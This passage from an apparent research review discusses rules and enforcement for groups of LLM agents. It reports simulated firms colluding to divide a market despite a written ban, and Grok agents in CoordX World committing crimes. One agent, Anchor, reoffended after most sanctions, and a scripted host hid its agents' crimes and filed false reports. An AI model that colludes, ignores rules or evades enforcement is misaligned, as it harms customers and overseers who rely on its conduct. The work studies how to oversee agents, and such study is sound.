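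The researchers compared three versions of the market. One had no rules against collusion, and another added a written ban to the agents' instructions. In the third, a program checked for signs of market division and imposed penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profits, and then a suspension that forced its output to zero. It could earn credits towards a lower fine by behaving better for two consecutive rounds.

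Each version ran 90 times, with different pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The collusion score in the table runs from 0 to 4. It measures how far the firms' specialisation, and each product's dependence on one firm, exceeded what ordinary competition would produce.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
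| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban had inconsistent effects. It lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok pairs but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini pairs. Enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings.

These results are good evidence that a written ban doesn't reliably restrain these models when they are also told to maximise profit. The evidence that customers were better off is weaker. The program checked for concentration and specialisation, which also determine the collusion score, so firms could improve their scores just by avoiding those patterns. Part of the 16% fall in profits was the fines themselves. Firms also received a notice every round with their current standing and advice on how to recover it, which may have helped independently of the fines.

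The firms also did not simply learn to obey. The program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run, but only 12 suspensions. Having so few suspensions was probably better for customers, because suspending one of two firms leaves the other with a monopoly.

### A town where nobody enforced the law

A fine directly reduces profit, the only thing these firms were told to pursue. Agents with more varied aims may respond differently. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town where agents with roles such as scientist or conflict mediator can talk, work, vote and attack one another. The software enforces some limits regardless of what agents argue, such as allowing them to vote only at the town hall. The researchers ran five towns for 15 days from the same starting conditions, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. The outcomes ranged from stable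 government by discussion to the death of every agent. Models also behaved differently in the mixed town than among copies of themselves.

The town had a constitution and a police station, but reporting a crime had no effect. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, asked what would happen if somebody enforced the rules. The original software isn't public, so they built a smaller version called CoordX World. It had ten agents and 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. Every agent used the same Grok model, because the Grok town had been the most violent and lost all ten agents within four days.

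In four studies totaling 79 runs, the three researchers tested technology they had designed themselves. Two of them created the CoordX protocol, which records each action as a signed entry that others can verify, and all three designed the system of rules that decides which entries are valid. To limit the effect of this conflict of interest, they registered each study in advance and published the code and the results of every run.

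In one version of the town, the software blocked every attempt to punch, intimidate, steal or set fire to a building. Across 18 runs with this rule, it blocked 341 attempts and no crime took place. This shows that the software worked, but it doesn't show that the agents became more peaceful, because they had no way to commit a crime.

Preventing crimes left some problems unsolved. Blocked agents kept trying to commit crimes. In another version that allowed a limited number of each crime, agents in one run used up their quota of intimidation and switched to punching. One of the first three crime-free towns still collapsed because agents ran out of energy. Signing every action without enforcing any rule made no meaningful difference.

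### Punishing crimes afterwards

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then compared prevention with deterrence. In the deterrence versions, crimes were not blocked, but a victim or witness could report them, and the offender lost points if the report was proven. Some towns relied on witnesses, whose reports succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over similar crimes. In others, the signed record proved every accurate report.

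At first, agents could file reports only at the police station, and few did. Over five runs of each version, there were 191 crimes with no enforcement, 267 with witness reports and 260 with the signed record. The increase came from one agent, Anchor, whose crimes rose from 152 to about 250. Crimes by the other nine agents fell from 39 to 18 with witness reports and 9 with the signed record.

The next study let agents file reports from anywhere, which gave deterrence a better chance.

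| | Witness reports | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Reports proven | 21 of 50 | 36 of 39 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

Better proof was associated with less crime, particularly among the other agents. But the instructions for the signed-record towns also included a warning that a reported crime would always be proven, and this warning may have mattered more than the proof. Results also varied widely between runs with identical rules, and there were only five runs of each kind.

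Sanctions had no visible effect on Anchor, which received 54 of the 57. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Prevention avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reports.

### Playing for points or playing a part

Enforcement changed the firms' conduct but not Anchor's, possibly because the expected sanction in the town was smaller than the gain from crime. An agent that intimidated someone gained 80 points of Influence, a score that raised its pay for work, and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Since agents reported only about a third of crimes, Hyland-Wood and colleagues use the sanction formula to estimate the expected sanction at about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses, both below the 80 gained. Even with certain proof, agents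 would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations for the expected sanction to exceed the gain. In the market, a program checked the firms every round, whether or not anyone complained.

An agent that cared only about points would therefore be expected to persist as Anchor did. Other evidence suggests that Anchor was following its role instead. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict, not as a drawback. In an earlier study, removing the benefits of Influence should have reduced crime if agents were chasing those benefits, but crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three.

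It is unclear when incentives work. Agents told to maximise points or profit often respond to them, as they did in *CoopEval* and in the simulated market, but agents playing a role may not. However, the traders in Ng and Shen's market also wanted points, and they still broke some of their contracts despite a penalty. The market and the town differed in model, detection and payoffs as well as in the agents' aims. A fairer test would use the same town, with a sanction large enough to make crime unprofitable, and change only Anchor's profile.

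A sanction can also fail because agents punish the wrong party. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) examines a public goods game in which players can punish one another after seeing what each has contributed. Punishment can sustain contributions in human groups, but it slightly reduced them among the simulated players. With models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, players that contributed more tended to receive more punishment. This makes *q* larger than *p* in the earlier condition, so raising the fine makes cooperation less attractive.

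Pierucci and colleagues claim that a well-designed institution makes compliance an agent's best choice whatever its inner goals. That is true only if the sanction is large when measured by those goals. A fine of 210 points won't deter an agent that gives points no weight, and an institution usually can't see what goals another company has given its agents.

Some sanctions limit harm even when they don't deter. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several, including cutting off an agent's access to communication channels, shared memory or tools. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that many agents edit, uses slower access and suspended privileges to contain agents that may not remember an earlier punishment. If the problem continues, the system notifies the agent's operator, who can pause and repair the agent.

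Operators may be a better target for deterrence than agents. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability don't deter agents, whose identities are temporary, and recommend that every agent have an identifiable party responsible for its actions. A company that has to pay for its agent's conduct has a reason to change the agent's instructions. In CoordX World, rewriting Anchor's profile would probably have prevented more crime than its 54 sanctions.

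### When the referee cheats

Both kinds of enforcement depend on whoever applies the rules. In the first three studies, one honest program did everything, so an ordinary central log could have provided the same proof as the CoordX record. The fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them cheat.

In the central version, one organisation ran the platform. It blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. When it cheated, it let its own agents' crimes through, deleted them from the log and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. In the shared version, every organisation kept its own copy of the log. An action took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's own accepted it. A report led to a sanction only if organisations other than the accused agent's own found the crime in their copies. The figures are totals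 over five runs of each version.

| | Crimes that went through | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | None filed |
| Dishonest central host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, everyone honest | 0 | None filed |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor, which belonged to the dishonest host's organisation, committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against its own colleagues. Agents filed 42 complaints, and the host upheld none.

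These results also follow from the design, because the researchers scripted the cheating. They treated the figures in the table as checks that the software worked, not as hypotheses about agents. They wanted to learn how the agents would respond to a dishonest host. They expected the other organisations' agents to stop filing complaints that had no effect, but complaints rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second. The agents could have proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation, but none did. Two simulated days gave them little time to react, but nothing in the runs suggests that a group of agents will correct a corrupt institution on its own.

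The shared record has weaknesses that the study didn't test. Every organisation can veto the others' actions, and a real rival might use its veto to block harmless ones, but the cheating organisation in the study never did. Two organisations lying together could also uphold a false report against the third. The agents had no way to attack the protocol itself.

Prevention also works only for rules that software can check with certainty, such as which tool an agent is calling and how often the agent has called it before. Software can't determine whether a permitted message is misleading. It also couldn't easily have stopped the two firms from dividing their market, since making a lot of one product and little of another is legal in a single round. The harm comes from a pattern over many rounds, which an institution can usually punish only after it appears. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore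 recommend prevention for actions that must never happen, and deterrence for harms that software can't block in advance.

A strict rule can also block useful work. The CoordX rules removed only four of 39 tools, all for criminal acts, and the researchers didn't measure what honest agents lose when rules cover more ordinary actions. They cite CaMeL, a security system for single agents. Agents using it completed 77% of test tasks, compared with 84% without it.

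### Seven principles for AI institutions

Törnberg draws on research on human institutions to propose seven principles for institutions made up of AI agents. The main example is a scientific journal in which agents write and review the papers.

| Principle | How it might apply to the journal |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers |
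| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their authority by making good decisions, and authors can appeal |
| Different functions stay separate | One process judges whether a paper is sound, and another how much attention it deserves |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing one another's |
| Criticism leads to correction | The journal rewards replications and links corrections to later work that relied on the error |
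| People direct the agents | People set the research goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| The institution learns | People compare different rules by experiment and revise them |

Törnberg hasn't tested any of these on matched groups of agents, as the proposed research programme would. MoltJournal, a working journal for AI agents, uses the first five, but Törnberg designed and runs it and hasn't yet reported whether they improve the results.

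Other experiments indirectly support some of the principles. Independent judgement has the best support, from the studies of correlated errors described earlier. Correlated errors could also weaken enforcement if a language model judged the violations. The market experiment avoided this problem by using fixed calculations to detect collusion, though firms may learn to stay just below the thresholds.

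The dishonest host illustrates the case for accountable authority, since nobody could appeal its decisions. In a small example of institutional learning, researchers in the market experiment screened several sets of penalties, tried the best on a second family of models and fixed the rules before the main runs. Evidence on separating functions is less encouraging. In Shen and colleagues' simulated consultancy, agents with narrow jobs rarely considered who the whole plan would harm. Separating the production of work from its evaluation may still be sensible, but someone has to remain responsible for the result.

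None of these experiments tests whether making agents contribute improves an institution, or how people should direct one. Törnberg separates what a group of agents can accomplish from whether it stays within the goals and limits that people have set. The July 2026 agents accomplished a lot but did badly at staying within those goals and limits. Even an experiment that measures whether a group stays within its goals can't show that the goals are legitimate.

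### Who writes the rules, and who can object?

Reid and colleagues divide systems by who can set the rules. A company that owns every agent can impose them. When several organisations share a system, they can agree on rules among themselves, or a platform can set terms for everyone who joins. The open internet has no central authority, and rules depend on voluntary standards. A shared system needs an agreement on matters such as liability and disputes, and software to carry out that agreement. CoordX provides part of the software, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to decide what it should forbid.

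Agreement among the participants isn't enough to make a rule good. If the two firms in the simulated market wrote their own rules, they might ban competition instead of collusion. They could then use the same public file, detector and fines to punish either firm for entering its rival's half of the market. A record that every seller checks would make the cartel more reliable, and nobody keeping a copy would represent the customers. In such a market, someone other than the sellers, such as a competition authority, must have some of the power to set rules.

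Letting agents make the laws raises a similar problem. In Emergence World, agents can vote on proposals to create rules, redistribute resources or punish particular agents. A proposal passes if 70% of the eligible agents present at the town hall approve it. This is useful for studying how agents govern themselves, but in a real system it would leave out the people whose money or data the agents control, unless those people could overrule the vote.

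Törnberg draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between everyday rules, rules for making collective decisions, and constitutional rules about who holds authority. Agents might be free to adjust the everyday rules, for example by changing how they divide a queue, while people keep control of the goals, the acceptable risks and the power to change the constitution. People then wouldn't have to approve every action, which would be impossible at the speed agents work. But agents could still gain influence gradually through informal habits that the written rules don't cover, so someone has to watch how the institution works in practice.

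Human authority can serve narrow interests too. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that an AI system can follow its company's wishes perfectly and still harm people if the company's goals conflict with theirs. For example, a user may want meaningful friendships, but the platform measures time spent scrolling, and its investors measure revenue. Edelman and colleagues want institutions and AI systems to use richer descriptions of what people value, including the reasons behind their choices. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical. Törnberg likewise argues that those who set an institution's goals should answer to the people it affects.

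Those people also need a way to challenge decisions. In the simulated market, a fined firm could recover its standing by changing its output, but it had no way to argue that the detector was wrong. The dishonest host in CoordX World applied the rules and also judged complaints about how it applied them. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes that separate bodies write the rules, do the work and judge the results. This design is untested and relies on a blockchain system from Ruan's own organisation. An independent appeal would need at least a record that the accused can inspect and a judge that neither side controls.

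Appeals may also come too late. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organisation or sent it data, its owner usually can't reverse this alone, and contracts and courts work at human speed. A firm can recover a wrongful fine on appeal, but an appeal can't undo a rival having seen its customer list. The rules should hold irreversible actions like sending that list until a person approves them.
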